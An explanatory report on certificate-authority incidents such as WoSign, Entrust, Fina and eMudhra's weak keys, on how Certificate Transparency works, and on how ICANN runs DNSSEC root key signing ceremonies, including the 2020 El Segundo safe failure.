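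In September 2026 attackers obtained certificates for domains they did not own, though the CAs had done nothing wrong. The attackers took control of the registries for .gh, .sl and .as, the national domains of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa, and changed the DNS records of selected names. Akamai's *When DNS Trust Breaks* (2026) counts at least twelve certificates for Google and YouTube names, eleven from Let's Encrypt and one from ZeroSSL, all of which the CAs had revoked by 1 October. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack three country-code domain registries, obtain HTTPS certificates for Google domains* (2026) reports Google's public statement that it had no reason to blame the CAs. CAs check whether an applicant controls a name's DNS records, and for those days the attackers did. CAA records couldn't help because they are DNS records too.

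These certificates do not count as mis-issued because the CAs followed the rules, but they would have put visitors to the hijacked sites at the same risk as mis-issued ones.

### Companies that knew the rule

The industry forbade CAs to sign website certificates with SHA-1, an ageing hash function, from 1 January 2016. WoSign, a Chinese CA, kept doing so for some customers and dated the certificates December 2015. CAs write the dates on their own certificates, so browsers could not detect the backdating. Mozilla's investigators discovered it in the summer of 2016 from dozens of certificates whose dates clustered oddly in December. They also found that WoSign had bought StartCom, an Israeli CA, without telling Mozilla, and that both companies had denied it. Mozilla's list of faults also included a certificate covering the main domain of GitHub, the code-hosting site, which WoSign issued to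 a man who controlled one GitHub subdomain.

Firefox stopped accepting WoSign and StartCom certificates dated after 21 October 2016. WoSign could evade this cutoff by backdating certificates, as it had recently done, so Mozilla threatened to remove the roots immediately if it caught the company doing so again. Mozilla also refused to accept further audits from the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young, which had audited WoSign. Chrome's more recent cutoffs use the dates in the public logs, which a CA can't set on its own.

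Entrust, a long-established North American CA, was mainly at fault for its reluctance to revoke faulty certificates. In March 2024 it reported that more than 26,000 of its certificates lacked a web link that the rules required. The omission endangered nobody, but Entrust kept issuing certificates with the same defect while it argued that it shouldn't have to revoke them, and then it missed the revocation deadline. Commenters on Mozilla's bug tracker connected this with similar delays and broken promises from earlier years. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates that autumn, and Mozilla followed a month later. Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo at the start of 2025, according to Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust*.

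Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina, apparently through carelessness, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public DNS service run by the US company Cloudflare. Fina told Cloudflare that they were for internal testing. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports no sign of abuse. An attacker would have needed the private key, a position on the victim's network path, and a victim whose software trusted Fina. The most widely used browsers were safe because the root stores of Google, Mozilla and Apple did not include Fina. Microsoft's did, which exposed Windows software that relied on it.

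### eMudhra's guessable keys

The most serious case of 2026 involved CA private keys that anyone could compute from the public certificates. An elliptic-curve private key is a number *d*, and the public key is the point *d × G*, where *G* is a fixed starting point that everybody uses. Computing the point from *d* is easy, but working back to *d* is impractical as long as *d* is a random number of the proper size, 384 bits for this curve. eMudhra, an Indian CA, had nominally put into service eight subordinate CAs whose private keys were numbers below 256. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight keys, one of which was the number 4, by computing 1 × *G*, 2 × *G* and so on until the result matched a certificate.

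Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026) reports that eMudhra told Mozilla a faulty script had made weak copies of sound keys at a key ceremony in April 2025, and that staff had sent the copies for signing by mistake. Six of the eight keys could sign website certificates, and two could sign certificates for software publishers. Sectigo, the successor to Comodo's CA business, had cross-signed all eight, meaning it had certified the same keys under its own root. Removing eMudhra's root would therefore not have been enough to end trust in them.

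Sectigo had warned eMudhra in June 2025 that the revocation lists of six eMudhra subordinate CAs had invalid signatures, according to eMudhra's report on Mozilla Bugzilla (2025). eMudhra treated this as a configuration error. In hindsight, it had probably signed the lists with the strong keys, while the certificates contained the weak ones.

On 17 October 2026 a researcher who goes by Wayne signed a short message with each of the eight keys and sent the results to the browser makers. The report reached Mozilla at 20:06 UTC, and Firefox was blocking the certificates by 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Chrome blocked them the same day, and eMudhra revoked them the next day.

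This was a failure of custody, though an unusual one, because the secret could be read from the public certificate for about 18 months. Helme points out that an ordinary key theft has a thief and a date, which help investigators judge the damage, and here there was neither. No website certificate from the eight CAs had appeared in the Certificate Transparency logs, so Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari would have rejected a forged one. Programs such as curl, a common download tool, do not consult the logs and by default do not check revocation. Nobody can say whether an attacker used the keys against such programs.

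On 7 November, eMudhra revoked eight more keys that it had earlier described as unaffected. Mahadik (2026) reported in *eMudhra security incident* that these keys were strong and at least one had signed certificates for customers, but the company could not show that staff had followed its own rules when moving them in and out of HSMs. eMudhra has found no sign that anyone copied the keys. By 7 November, its board had already decided to leave the global market for website certificates.

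### How often is the CA's own key at fault?

People in the industry often remark that mis-issuance rarely involves a stolen CA key. The best-documented cases fit the remark fairly well.

| Case | Year | Certificates | Did a private key leave its HSM? | What failed | Who noticed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comodo | 2011 | 9 | No, according to Comodo | A partner's account | Comodo | Certificates blocked; CA stayed trusted |
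| TURKTRUST | 2011, disclosed 2013 | 2 with CA powers | Not the CA's; a customer's key with CA powers was in a firewall | Wrong certificate template | Chrome's built-in check | Lost special status in Chrome |
| CNNIC and MCS | 2015 | 1 with CA powers | Not CNNIC's; MCS's key was in a proxy | Reliance on a contract | Chrome's built-in check | Chrome and Firefox refused new certificates |
| Symantec | 2015–2017 | 127 to over 30,000 in the 2017 dispute | No evidence of it | Staff testing; supervision of partners | Google and Ayer, from public logs | Gradual removal; business sold |
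| WoSign | 2016 | Dozens backdated | No evidence of it | Honesty of the company | Mozilla and outside researchers | New certificates refused |
| Let's Encrypt | 2020 | 3,048,289 | No | Software for CAA checks | A user's forum post, then staff | 1.7 million revoked; CA stayed trusted |
| Entrust | 2024 | Over 26,000 | No | Refusal to revoke promptly | Commenters on Mozilla's tracker pressed the point | New certificates refused; business sold |
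| SSL.com | 2025 | 11 | No | Software for e-mail checks | An outside researcher | Certificates revoked; CA stayed trusted |
| Fina | 2024–2025 | 12 for 1.1.1.1 | No evidence of it | No check of who controlled the address | Outsiders reading public logs | Certificates revoked |
| DigiCert | 2026 | 27 | No evidence of it | Support staff's computers | An outside researcher | 60 revoked; CA stayed trusted |
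| eMudhra | 2025, disclosed 2026 | 8 with CA powers | Staff exported keys; anyone could compute the eight weak ones | Key creation | An outside researcher | Root removed; CA left the market |

The table leans towards famous cases, so a systematic count is a better guide to the usual causes. *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, by Serrano, Hadan and Camp (2019), analysed 379 incidents drawn from more than 1,300 reports. Software bugs were the largest cause, at 24%, according to a Sectigo podcast that went through the study's tables. Help Net Security's *Analysis reveals the most common causes behind mis-issued SSL/TLS certificates* lists the other main causes as failure to follow the rules and CAs putting their own interests first, for example by backdating certificates. Theft of a CA's key is not among the common causes.

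Typical incidents in Mozilla's tracker today are even more mundane. CA/Browser Forum's *October 2025 Mozilla News* (2025) reports about fifty compliance cases, including 31 audit findings and three filed as mis-issuance. In May 2026, Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026) announced the replacement of several CA certificates because they lacked a field the rules had begun to require.

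These counts include only what people report, which limits what we can conclude from them. A CA that publishes every small error will look worse than one that hides its errors. Someone who steals a CA key has every reason to keep quiet, and certificates signed elsewhere would not appear in the CA's own records. A newer study, *PKI incident reporting trends* (2025), covers 2001 to 2021 and accepts only public and reliable sources, a sensible rule that also excludes any theft nobody discovered. Much of the record also comes from years when outsiders could see a forged certificate only if it turned up in someone's browser.

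For known cases, the claim holds if it covers only the theft of a CA's own key from its HSM. It is weaker if it covers every key that can sign for the web. EGO's and MCS's keys could do so and sat in network equipment, and eMudhra's eight were open to anyone who tried. Customers' ordinary keys are exposed even more often. Mozilla Bugzilla's *SHECA* (2025) concerns 18,838 certificates from a CA in Shanghai whose online interfaces had generated private keys, and a third party reported that case too.

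### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency (CT) keeps a list of issued certificates on machines outside the CA, which DigiNotar lacked. Google began the project after DigiNotar and similar incidents. *Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs* (Korzhitskii and Carlsson, 2020) describes CT logs as public, auditable and append-only. Chrome has required CT for all new website certificates since 2018.

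1. The CA prepares a "precertificate", which has the contents of the planned certificate plus a marker that makes browsers refuse it. The CA submits this to several logs, which companies such as Google and Cloudflare operate.
2. Each log checks that the precertificate chains to a root on the log's own list. It then returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a promise to add the entry to the public record within a fixed time, traditionally 24 hours.
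3. The CA places the timestamps in the final certificate and signs it.
4. The browser checks the timestamps when it connects to the site. Chrome requires two or three, depending on how long the certificate lasts, and they must come from logs with at least two different operators. Without them, it rejects the certificate.
5. Monitors download the logs' entries and search them for names they care about. A bank can run a monitor itself or subscribe to one.

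The logs are structured so that tampering can be detected. Software computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of every entry, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this with the results until a single value represents the whole log. The operator signs this value at intervals. Proving that a certificate is among *n* entries takes only about log₂ *n* hashes, or about 30 for a billion entries. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. An operator that had deleted an entry could not produce this proof.

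A dishonest log can still issue a timestamp and never add the entry. A browser could catch this by asking the log for a proof, but the request would reveal which site the user was visiting. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to ask without revealing the site. The requirement for several independent log operators is a cruder protection, which works by forcing a forger to get more than one of them to cheat.

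CT exposed both Symantec incidents, and outsiders used it to find the certificates Fina had wrongly issued. After the registry hijacks of 2026, Google used the logs to find other victims, including several global brands, though it warned that it might have missed some. CT also makes a stolen issuing key of little use against Chrome unless the thief logs each forged certificate, where its target may see it.

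However, the logs record false certificates as readily as true ones, and a false certificate works from the moment the CA signs it. The Google and YouTube certificates from the hijacks appeared from 22 September, and the last of them were no longer valid by 1 October, which left attackers several days to use them. Fina issued its first certificate for 1.1.1.1 a year and a half before anyone raised the alarm. Cloudflare, which sells CT alerts to its own customers, admitted that it should have noticed. Its monitoring did not cover certificates for bare IP addresses, and it received so many alerts that staff had trouble finding the important ones. A small organisation that has never heard of CT will do no better. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* reports Google's advice that owners should also monitor domains they have parked and forgotten,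 which are the least likely to be watched.

Code-signing certificates mostly fall outside the system, so CT could not have exposed the ones that DigiCert's attacker obtained.

### Do browser makers apply distrust evenly?

Removal from a root store is the only penalty that most CAs have reason to fear, and a few companies decide when to impose it. Critics say these companies are more lenient with large, familiar CAs. Comodo stayed in the root stores in 2011 after attackers obtained certificates through it, but CNNIC was removed in 2015 over the MCS case, in which no attack was ever shown. CNNIC called Google's decision unacceptable. Symantec had about a year and a half between Google's first proposal and the final cutoff, and a buyer ready to take over its customers, whereas DigiNotar had a few days.

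The sharpest complaint concerns Entrust, which lost trust even though its original defect was harmless and other CAs have also missed revocation deadlines. In Mozilla Bugzilla's *Microsoft PKI Services*, a commenter asked how Microsoft's CA could choose not to revoke all its faulty certificates in time and still hope to stay trusted, when Entrust had lost trust over a similar event. The commenter argued that Microsoft should have found revocation easier than most CAs, since it issues certificates only where it controls the keys. Microsoft and Google each run both a CA and a root store, so neither can be entirely neutral about a competing CA.

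Browser makers reply that they judge a pattern of conduct, and the comparison between Let's Encrypt and Entrust supports them fairly well. Both failed to revoke certificates on time, but Let's Encrypt stopped issuing within minutes, published its reasoning, and revoked the riskiest certificates first, while Entrust kept issuing and disputed the criticism. Symantec is the best evidence that size doesn't protect a certificate authority, because it had a very large market share and browsers still stopped trusting its certificates.

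Large CAs do seem to get more time to fix their faults. Google weighs a root's value to Chrome's users against its risk, and a CA with millions of customers has more value whatever its conduct. This is defensible, since breaking a large part of the web would hurt the users the penalty is meant to protect. It also means that a small CA can be removed over a fault that a large one would get a chance to repair. It is unclear how often that happens, because the root programs explain their removals at length but seldom explain why they left a CA alone.

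Root stores do not all trust the same CAs. Microsoft trusted Fina, but the other three big stores did not. A post on the blog Unmitigated Risk argues that attackers will look for CAs like this, small ones with poor controls that some widely used software still trusts, and that one vendor's trust should count for less when the others reject the CA. The stores agreed quickly about eMudhra's eight certificates but have treated its roots more cautiously. Mozilla removed the root above the weak keys. The Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* reported in October that Mozilla had left an older root in place for the time being.

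How much the penalty hurts also depends on the company. DigiNotar did not survive it, but eMudhra could afford to leave the website certificate business, which brought in roughly 1% of its revenue. Its shares still fell by about a third in three days. Its co-founder told Financial Express (*eMudhra exits global certificate business after security lapse*, 2026) that the business served a single North American customer with about 30,000 certificates. That customer had to replace its certificates.

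## How does a DNSSEC root key signing ceremony run?

Browser makers can drop a certificate authority that misbehaves, but the DNS root has no substitute, so ICANN relies on strict rules about who may use the root's key signing key (KSK), when, and in whose presence. The latest ceremony, the sixty-third, took place at Culpeper on 12 November 2026. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63*, it did not need the backup date. Its one objective was to sign Verisign's zone signing key (ZSK) for the first quarter of 2027.

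### Two sites and a quarterly calendar

ICANN keeps the KSK at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, near Los Angeles, and its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) manages it. Each site has its own HSMs, safes and crypto officers, who are outside volunteers whose credentials unlock the HSMs. Ceremonies normally alternate between the sites, which keeps both in working order. If a disaster closes one site, ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) commits PTI to restoring essential operations within 48 hours and recovering fully at the other site within a week.

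PTI generates a new KSK at one site, and couriers take encrypted copies to the other in sealed, numbered bags. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the copies to be safely stored at every site before the key enters service. If the chain of custody breaks on the way, PTI must treat the key as compromised and never put it into service.

Ceremonies normally take place four times a year, but the pandemic cut them to two in 2020 and two in 2021. In 2026 they fell on 11 February, 30 April, 12 August and 12 November, and each produced the signatures for the following quarter. A month or two before each ceremony, Verisign sends IANA a key signing request, a file of the public keys that the KSK should sign. The file contains no secrets, but a substituted key in it would be disastrous.

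The quarter has nine ten-day slots, and the last is extended if the quarter is longer than 90 days. At the ceremony, the KSK signs a separate set of keys for each slot. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so neighbouring signatures overlap. Verisign then publishes the right set for each slot and can run the root zone for the whole quarter without anyone using the KSK again.

A ceremony must take place at least 33 days before its quarter begins. This allows for the worst case, in which the participants discover at the ceremony that they have lost the key. PTI would then have 48 hours to generate and publish a new one, and operators of validating resolvers would have at least 30 days to install it, leaving one day to spare. Ceremony 63 took place 50 days before its quarter, so PTI could have postponed it by more than two weeks.

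PTI could avoid much of this worry by signing years in advance, but except in a disaster, its rules forbid signatures that expire more than 180 days in the future. A thief who stole Verisign's ZSK could forge root data for as long as a valid KSK signature covered that key. Short-lived signatures limit how long a stolen key would be useful, but they require frequent ceremonies.

### Who takes part, and what nobody can do alone

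Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), crypto officers and recovery key share holders are Trusted Community Representatives (TCRs), volunteers from the technical community who are not affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign.

| Role | What the person holds or does | What the person cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | Runs the ceremony; holds the guard key, one of two keys needed for each officer's deposit box | Enter the ceremony room or the safe room; open either safe |
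| Internal witness | Staff member who watches and attests that the ceremony followed the procedure | Enter the ceremony room or the safe room |
| Equipment safe controller | Knows the combination of the safe with the HSMs | Get to the safe without an escort; open the other safe |
| Credentials safe controller | Knows the combination of the safe with the deposit boxes | Get to the safe without an escort; open a deposit box |
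| Crypto officer (7 per site) | Holds the second key to one deposit box, which contains that officer's credentials | Enter any secure area; open the box; unlock an HSM |
| Recovery key share holder (7 in all) | Keeps one share of the key that encrypts the KSK's backups, usually in a bank | Rebuild that key, which takes five shares; reach the backups |
| System administrator | Repairs equipment; holds the codes for programming the door and alarm systems | Enter the ceremony room or the safe room |
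| Auditor | Watches as an external witness and examines the records | Go anywhere unescorted; take part in controlling the key |

The rules also limit the roles one person can hold. Nobody may control both safes, and a crypto officer or safe controller may serve only one site. Nobody who helps control the KSK may also help control Verisign's ZSK. An outside auditor conducts an annual review against a standard called SOC 3. The review also tests IANA's paperwork, according to its *Root Zone KSK Operator Document Management Procedure* (2025).

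Unlocking the key takes at least seven people: an administrator, an internal witness, one controller for each of the two safes and three crypto officers. A signing ceremony also needs a second internal witness and a system administrator, for a total of nine. These two seem to be required because two authorised people must occupy the ceremony room at all times, and they can stay there while the administrator and the other witness are in the safe room.

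The system administrator's door codes seem to be a vulnerability, because the doors enforce the two-person rule and someone who can reprogram them might be able to weaken it. That person would still need both safe combinations, and the cameras would still be running.

The Trusted Community Representatives (TCRs) have no contractual duty to attend ceremonies. This makes them more independent of ICANN, which can't threaten to fire them, but it also means ICANN depends on the goodwill of 21 people who have other jobs.

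### From the front door to the signatures

At Ceremony 63, guests checked in from 11:30 a.m. and had lunch before the ceremony, which was scheduled to start at 1 p.m. and finish by 5:30 p.m. The published log files have start times in their names, so readers can follow the timing as well as the procedure.

Participants pass through three layers of controlled space before reaching the ceremony room. Crypto officers, safe controllers and visitors need an escort throughout. The safe room is a cage entered only from the ceremony room, and an administrator and an internal witness must open it together. A safe controller who knows the combination therefore cannot reach the safe alone.

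Each controller opens one safe. The equipment safe holds the HSMs and the encrypted backups of the KSK, and the credentials safe holds small deposit boxes. To open a box, an officer turns a personal key while the administrator turns the guard key. At least three officers must be present before anybody opens a box, so an officer can't access their own credentials in secret.

Every item from the safes is in a tamper-evident bag with a serial number. Participants compare each number with the one recorded when the bag was last sealed. If the numbers match and the seal is intact, the item has probably stayed in the bag since the last ceremony.

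Next the administrator starts the signing computer, a laptop with no network connection. It runs a small operating system from an image that IANA publishes beforehand with its SHA-256 hash. Anyone can download and study the image, and people in the room can check that the copy in use matches the hash. For Ceremony 63, IANA posted two releases, 2.0.1 and 3.0.0. These checks matter because an unlocked HSM signs whatever the connected computer submits, as it did at DigiNotar.

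Three crypto officers then insert their credentials into the HSM one at a time, entering a PIN if the device asks for one. The PIN is public, because IANA's published policy requires it to be 11223344 on every smartcard. At Ceremony 63, the HSM log started at 1:51 p.m. Once the HSM is activated, a quorum of officers must stay in the room until it is locked again.

The administrator loads Verisign's signing request from a portable drive, and the computer checks it. Each set of keys in the file must be signed with the current ZSK, to prove that the sender controls that key. The software also checks the key parameters and looks for proof linking the request to the previous one.

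Participants most need to catch a substituted file, so they also check the file's hash. Before the ceremony, PTI's staff compare the hash with Verisign by phone or another separate channel. At the ceremony, a Verisign representative whom the participants know can read the hash aloud, in person or over a loudspeaker phone, but the procedure allows the computer to link the request automatically to the previous one instead. If that link is missing, staff must confirm the request with Verisign by a separate channel before they may override the software.

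A matching hash shows that the file is the one Verisign sent, but the hash would still match if someone inside Verisign had put the wrong key into the request.

Signing took little time at Ceremony 63, where four runs of the signing software started between 2:25 and 2:39 p.m. The root was in the middle of replacing its KSK, so PTI prepared for more than one outcome. One run produced signatures for going ahead with the next phase, another for staying in the current phase, and two for backing out. Verisign can use whichever set fits when the time comes. In *DNS Root Key Signing* (2025), published by LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, a crypto officer who attended Ceremony 57 in April 2025 gives the same reason for the extra runs.

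### Putting everything back

The administrator copies the signed response to portable media to send to Verisign afterwards. Three officers then use their credentials to lock the HSM. ICANN prefers officers whose credentials were not used to unlock it, which presumably also tests more of the credentials. Switching the HSM off also locks the key.

The HSM, credentials and other equipment go into new sealed bags and back into the safes before anyone may leave. Participants sign at the end of the ceremony. Under ICANN's script for the seventh ceremony, in 2011, each participant was to sign the internal witness's copy and add their name, citizenship, and the date, time and time zone.

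PTI stores one copy of the audit logs securely off site and another with the signing system. Staff examine the logs after every ceremony, keep them on site for at least a year and archive them for at least ten. An intruder who controlled the signing computer could perhaps corrupt that day's log, but could not edit earlier ones.

IANA posts the proposed script, the annotated script, footage from three cameras, and the logs from the laptop and the HSM. Outsiders can compare the plan with the notes made during the ceremony.

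Ceremonies usually have some exceptions, or departures from the script. An officer writing for LACNIC said that Ceremony 57 was the first in two years of service without any. An exception can be as minor as a faulty cable or a mistyped command, but PTI treats every one as an incident. Under the procedure, the ceremony administrator alone decides how to handle it, after consulting the internal witness. This gives one person a lot of responsibility when the script no longer helps, but the decision is at least recorded in front of everyone.

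Most of the ceremony's time goes to the handling around the signatures. Ceremony 45 in May 2022, at which ICANN also issued new officer cards and destroyed an HSM, took 14 people and six hours, according to slides by Ondřej Filip, a crypto officer.

### The arithmetic of three out of seven

Three of seven officers can form 35 different trios, and any of them will do. A ceremony fails for lack of officers only if at least five of the seven are missing. Let *a* be the chance that any one officer is absent, and suppose that absences are independent, so that one officer's absence tells nothing about another's. The chance that fewer than three are available is then

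*a*⁷ + 7(1 − *a*)*a*⁶ + 21(1 − *a*)²*a*⁵

The three terms are the probabilities that exactly zero, one and two officers can come. Recovering the backups requires five of the seven share holders, which is harder to achieve.

| Chance that each holder is absent | Fewer than 3 of 7 available: no signing | Fewer than 5 of 7 available: no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 23% | 77% |
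| 90% | 97% | 99.98% |

With a 10% absence rate and four ceremonies a year, PTI would miss a quorum about once in 1,400 years on average. At the same absence rate, the recovery quorum would fail about one time in forty. PTI can tolerate that because it would need the share holders only in rare cases, such as the loss of the HSMs, and could usually wait for a missing holder to travel.

The weak assumption is that officers' absences are independent. Officers fall ill separately, but a border closure, a grounded airline or a war keeps several of them at home together. The 2020 pandemic was another such event. If an event like this raised everyone's chance of absence from 10% to 90% in one quarter out of a hundred, the overall chance of failure would rise from 0.02% to about 1%, or roughly one missed ceremony in 25 years. Almost all of that risk would come from the bad quarter. Adding an eighth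 officer would hardly help, but having an officer who lives within driving distance of the site might.

The figure of seven also overstates the redundancy a little, because PTI doesn't fly in all seven officers. Four took part in Ceremony 57. If only four plan to travel and each has a 10% chance of dropping out at the last moment, fewer than three will arrive about 5% of the time. The other three could fill in only if PTI reached them in time, though the backup date the next day helps if someone misses a connection.

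ICANN says that if 5% of the trusted people were dishonest, the chance of finding a group able to get past all the barriers would be under one in a million. The claim holds up if a site has two people in each of the four staff roles needed to reach the key. The chance that at least one of a pair is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, and the chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. Multiplying the chances for the four pairs and the officers gives 0.0975⁴ × 0.0038, or about one in three million.

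That answer depends on staffing. With four administrators and four internal witnesses able to enter the same site, the odds rise to slightly over one in a million, because each spare person might be dishonest. Spare holders make absences less dangerous but collusion easier, so any choice of *m* and *n* has to balance the two risks.

Independence is also doubtful here, because administrators and internal witnesses are staff and the safe controllers appear to be insiders too. If a bribe, a threat or a court order affected the whole organisation, only the officers would be left to object. Security would then depend entirely on them, and the chance that three of the seven are dishonest is about one in 270.

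Even that may be optimistic. The officers take home only a box key, and the credentials stay in the building. IANA's policy requires each site to have everything needed to activate its HSMs. When an officer loses a key, the procedure is to force the box open and replace the lock. So staff who controlled both safes could in principle drill three boxes, type the published PIN and use the KSK without any officer. They would have to do it on camera, and then explain three broken locks and torn bags at the next ceremony. The officers' keys therefore mainly protect against secret use, which is consistent with the policy calling "undetected" theft or use of the key completely unacceptable.

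Recovery share holders keep their shares far from the sites, so drilling into the safes in Culpeper or El Segundo would not yield the five shares needed to rebuild the key that decrypts the backups. A thief who had only the encrypted backups could not use them.

### The hardware now in use

The current KSK is stored in a Thales Luna USB HSM 7. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) explains the choice. In April 2023 IANA learned that the maker of its existing HSM, the Keyper PLUS, would stop producing it and offer no successor. The Keyper can't export a key to another manufacturer's device, so replacing the hardware also meant replacing the KSK. IANA chose the Luna over a Utimaco device because it has a built-in screen, which lets people in the room see what the device is doing, and because it backs up to a second dedicated HSM.

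The Luna looks less secure than the Keyper, because it was a candidate for level 3 of the FIPS 140 standard, while the Keyper had passed level 4, the highest. IANA considers the main difference to be active tamper monitoring, which erases the keys when somebody attacks the case, even if the device is switched off. IANA argued that it would respond to a physical break-in in the same way whichever level the device had, and that the battery needed for active monitoring is a possible point of failure. This is reasonable if somebody notices the break-in, but the Keyper would probably have been the better choice against a thief who removed a device unseen and worked on it elsewhere.

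With the Keyper, each site had its own set of credentials. The Luna uses the same authorisation credentials at both sites, so an officer's credentials from El Segundo would also work in Culpeper. ICANN accepted this because each officer still has a box key for only one site, which means the separation between sites now depends partly on physical rules instead of cryptography. ICANN's plan also gave the recovery share holders full sets of credentials.

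PTI introduced the new HSMs at Culpeper in April 2024, when it generated the new KSK, and at El Segundo that July. It has since added backup HSMs, including one at each site in the past year or so. The latest, which IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* calls Backup Hardware Security Module 3W, arrived at El Segundo in February 2026.

PTI has been destroying its older HSMs in stages. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* includes certificates for the destruction of HSMs 5E and 6E, from Culpeper, in the spring of 2026. The day before that ceremony, staff serviced both safes, with a script and cameras for each, a sensible precaution after the 2020 lock failure. In August PTI destroyed HSMs 5W and 6W, from El Segundo, as IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* records.

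Four Keypers apparently remain, two at each site, and they are still in use. The published HSM logs come from unit 7E in April 2026, 7W in August and 8E in November, all of which predate the Luna. The Keypers are probably still needed because they hold the only copies of the old KSK. To revoke that key, PTI has to publish key sets signed by both the old key and the new one. ICANN planned the revocation for the first quarter of 2027, the quarter for which Ceremony 63 produced the signatures.

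IANA has scheduled an ordinary signing ceremony for 10 February 2027 and a double ceremony for 29 and 30 April. On 29 April, PTI is to delete the old KSK and decommission the related materials. On 30 April, it is to introduce six new HSMs and generate another KSK, which would use a different signature algorithm if ICANN adopts its *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026).

Some of the preparation may already have begun, since IANA published the script and footage of an HSM acceptance test alongside the files of Ceremony 63. In such a test, staff compare the serial numbers of the device and its shipping bag with details the manufacturer sent separately. A device that passes goes into a new sealed bag until its first ceremony. There it signs a duplicate of that day's signing request, to prove that it works with the officers' credentials before PTI depends on either.

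## What happened when the root ceremony could not run as planned in 2020?

For ten years ICANN held every root ceremony on the date it had set. Staff worked around small problems the same day and never used the backup date. That changed in 2020, when a safe at El Segundo would not open in February and the pandemic kept the crypto officers at home in April.

### The safe at El Segundo

IANA had scheduled Ceremony 40 for Wednesday 12 February 2020, mainly to sign Verisign's ZSK for April to June. The manufacturer was ending support for the locks on the safes, so staff planned to open each safe before the ceremony and fit a newer lock. This worked on one safe, as a crypto officer who was there recounts in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020). On the other safe, the old lock failed on 11 February before they could replace it.

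Kim Davies, who runs the IANA functions at ICANN, gave the fullest account that June in *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020). He reports that the lock indicated the combination was correct, but the bolt did not retract. He attributes this to an electrical or mechanical failure but does not say which.

The jammed safe seems to have been the one for equipment, because APNIC's caption to a photograph of the drilling mentions a KSK device inside. The equipment safe held the signing laptop and two HSMs, so the spare HSM was behind the same lock as the other.

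Staff had to work out what was wrong without seeing inside. The person who knew the combination might have forgotten it or operated the lock incorrectly, which Davies calls "not unprecedented". Retrying was slow because locks of this kind impose longer waits after repeated errors. A clumsy repair could set off the tamper-resistant features of the lock or the safe.

That same evening, Davies told the ceremony's mailing list that one of the safes was inaccessible and that ICANN was postponing the ceremony (*Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, 2020). The next day he met the officers to agree on a repair. He announced that the repair was planned for Friday 14 February and that he hoped to hold the ceremony at 10 a.m. on Saturday (*Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40*, 2020).

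The team had a certified locksmith drill into the lock and remove the bolt, which APNIC's author notes is the manufacturer's own method for such a failure. They expected the work to take a few hours, but it took about 20, spread over two days, because the safe contained materials they had not met before and the drilling triggered the lock's anti-defeat mechanisms, which are meant to stop burglars. The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020) includes a picture of the locksmith, who had to work lying on the floor. Davies's slides list among the concerns the stamina of both the locksmith and the small group shut in a windowless room.

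At about 9 a.m. on Saturday, Davies wrote in a second *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) that the repair was still going on and the ceremony would start later that day. Shortly after 2 p.m., he reported in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (2020) that the safe was open and a new lock was being installed. He aimed to start at 4 p.m., which is midnight in UTC, the time standard IANA uses. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) gives the start as 5 p.m., and the signing log dates from 6:21 p.m. By then it was 16 February in UTC, so Davies counts a delay of four days, though it was three in California.

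The HSM needed three officers, and most officers had planned to stay only for the ceremony and its backup date. APNIC's author was one of three who could stay longer. There seems to have been no fourth, so one illness would have stopped the ceremony again. The participants skipped some optional steps, presumably including IANA's retirement of an old HSM, planned for that day. They finished just in time for the author to catch a postponed flight to Melbourne.

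### How outsiders could tell that the contents were safe

IANA assured the public in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) that the fault posed no threat to the material in the safe. That was plausible at the time, because the lock had failed shut. The danger was greater on Saturday, when someone who was not a regular participant had cut into a safe full of HSMs.

IANA handled the drilling as an administrative ceremony, a type it uses for work that does not involve unlocking an HSM, such as repairing equipment. It follows a script in these ceremonies, audits them to the same standard as the signing ceremonies, and invites any available officers. IANA published the annotated script and about 23 gigabytes of footage from three cameras, covering both days. Foley (2020) announced the files in *Root DNSSEC KSK Ceremony 40 Materials* on 7 March, three weeks after the event. For the earlier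 maintenance, IANA lists footage from one camera on 10 February and from two on 11 February.

The safe's contents should also have been in sealed bags, so anyone who handled an HSM while the safe was open would have had to break a seal or replace a bag in view of the cameras.

Security was weakest on Friday night, when the locksmith had started work on the safe but had not yet opened it. IANA's listed footage is divided into two days of work, and security during the night between them seems to have depended on human guards. The Register reports that staff took shifts to keep the location secure. The drilled lock still held the safe shut, so an intruder would have had to finish the hard work of opening it quietly and then hide the result from the locksmith.

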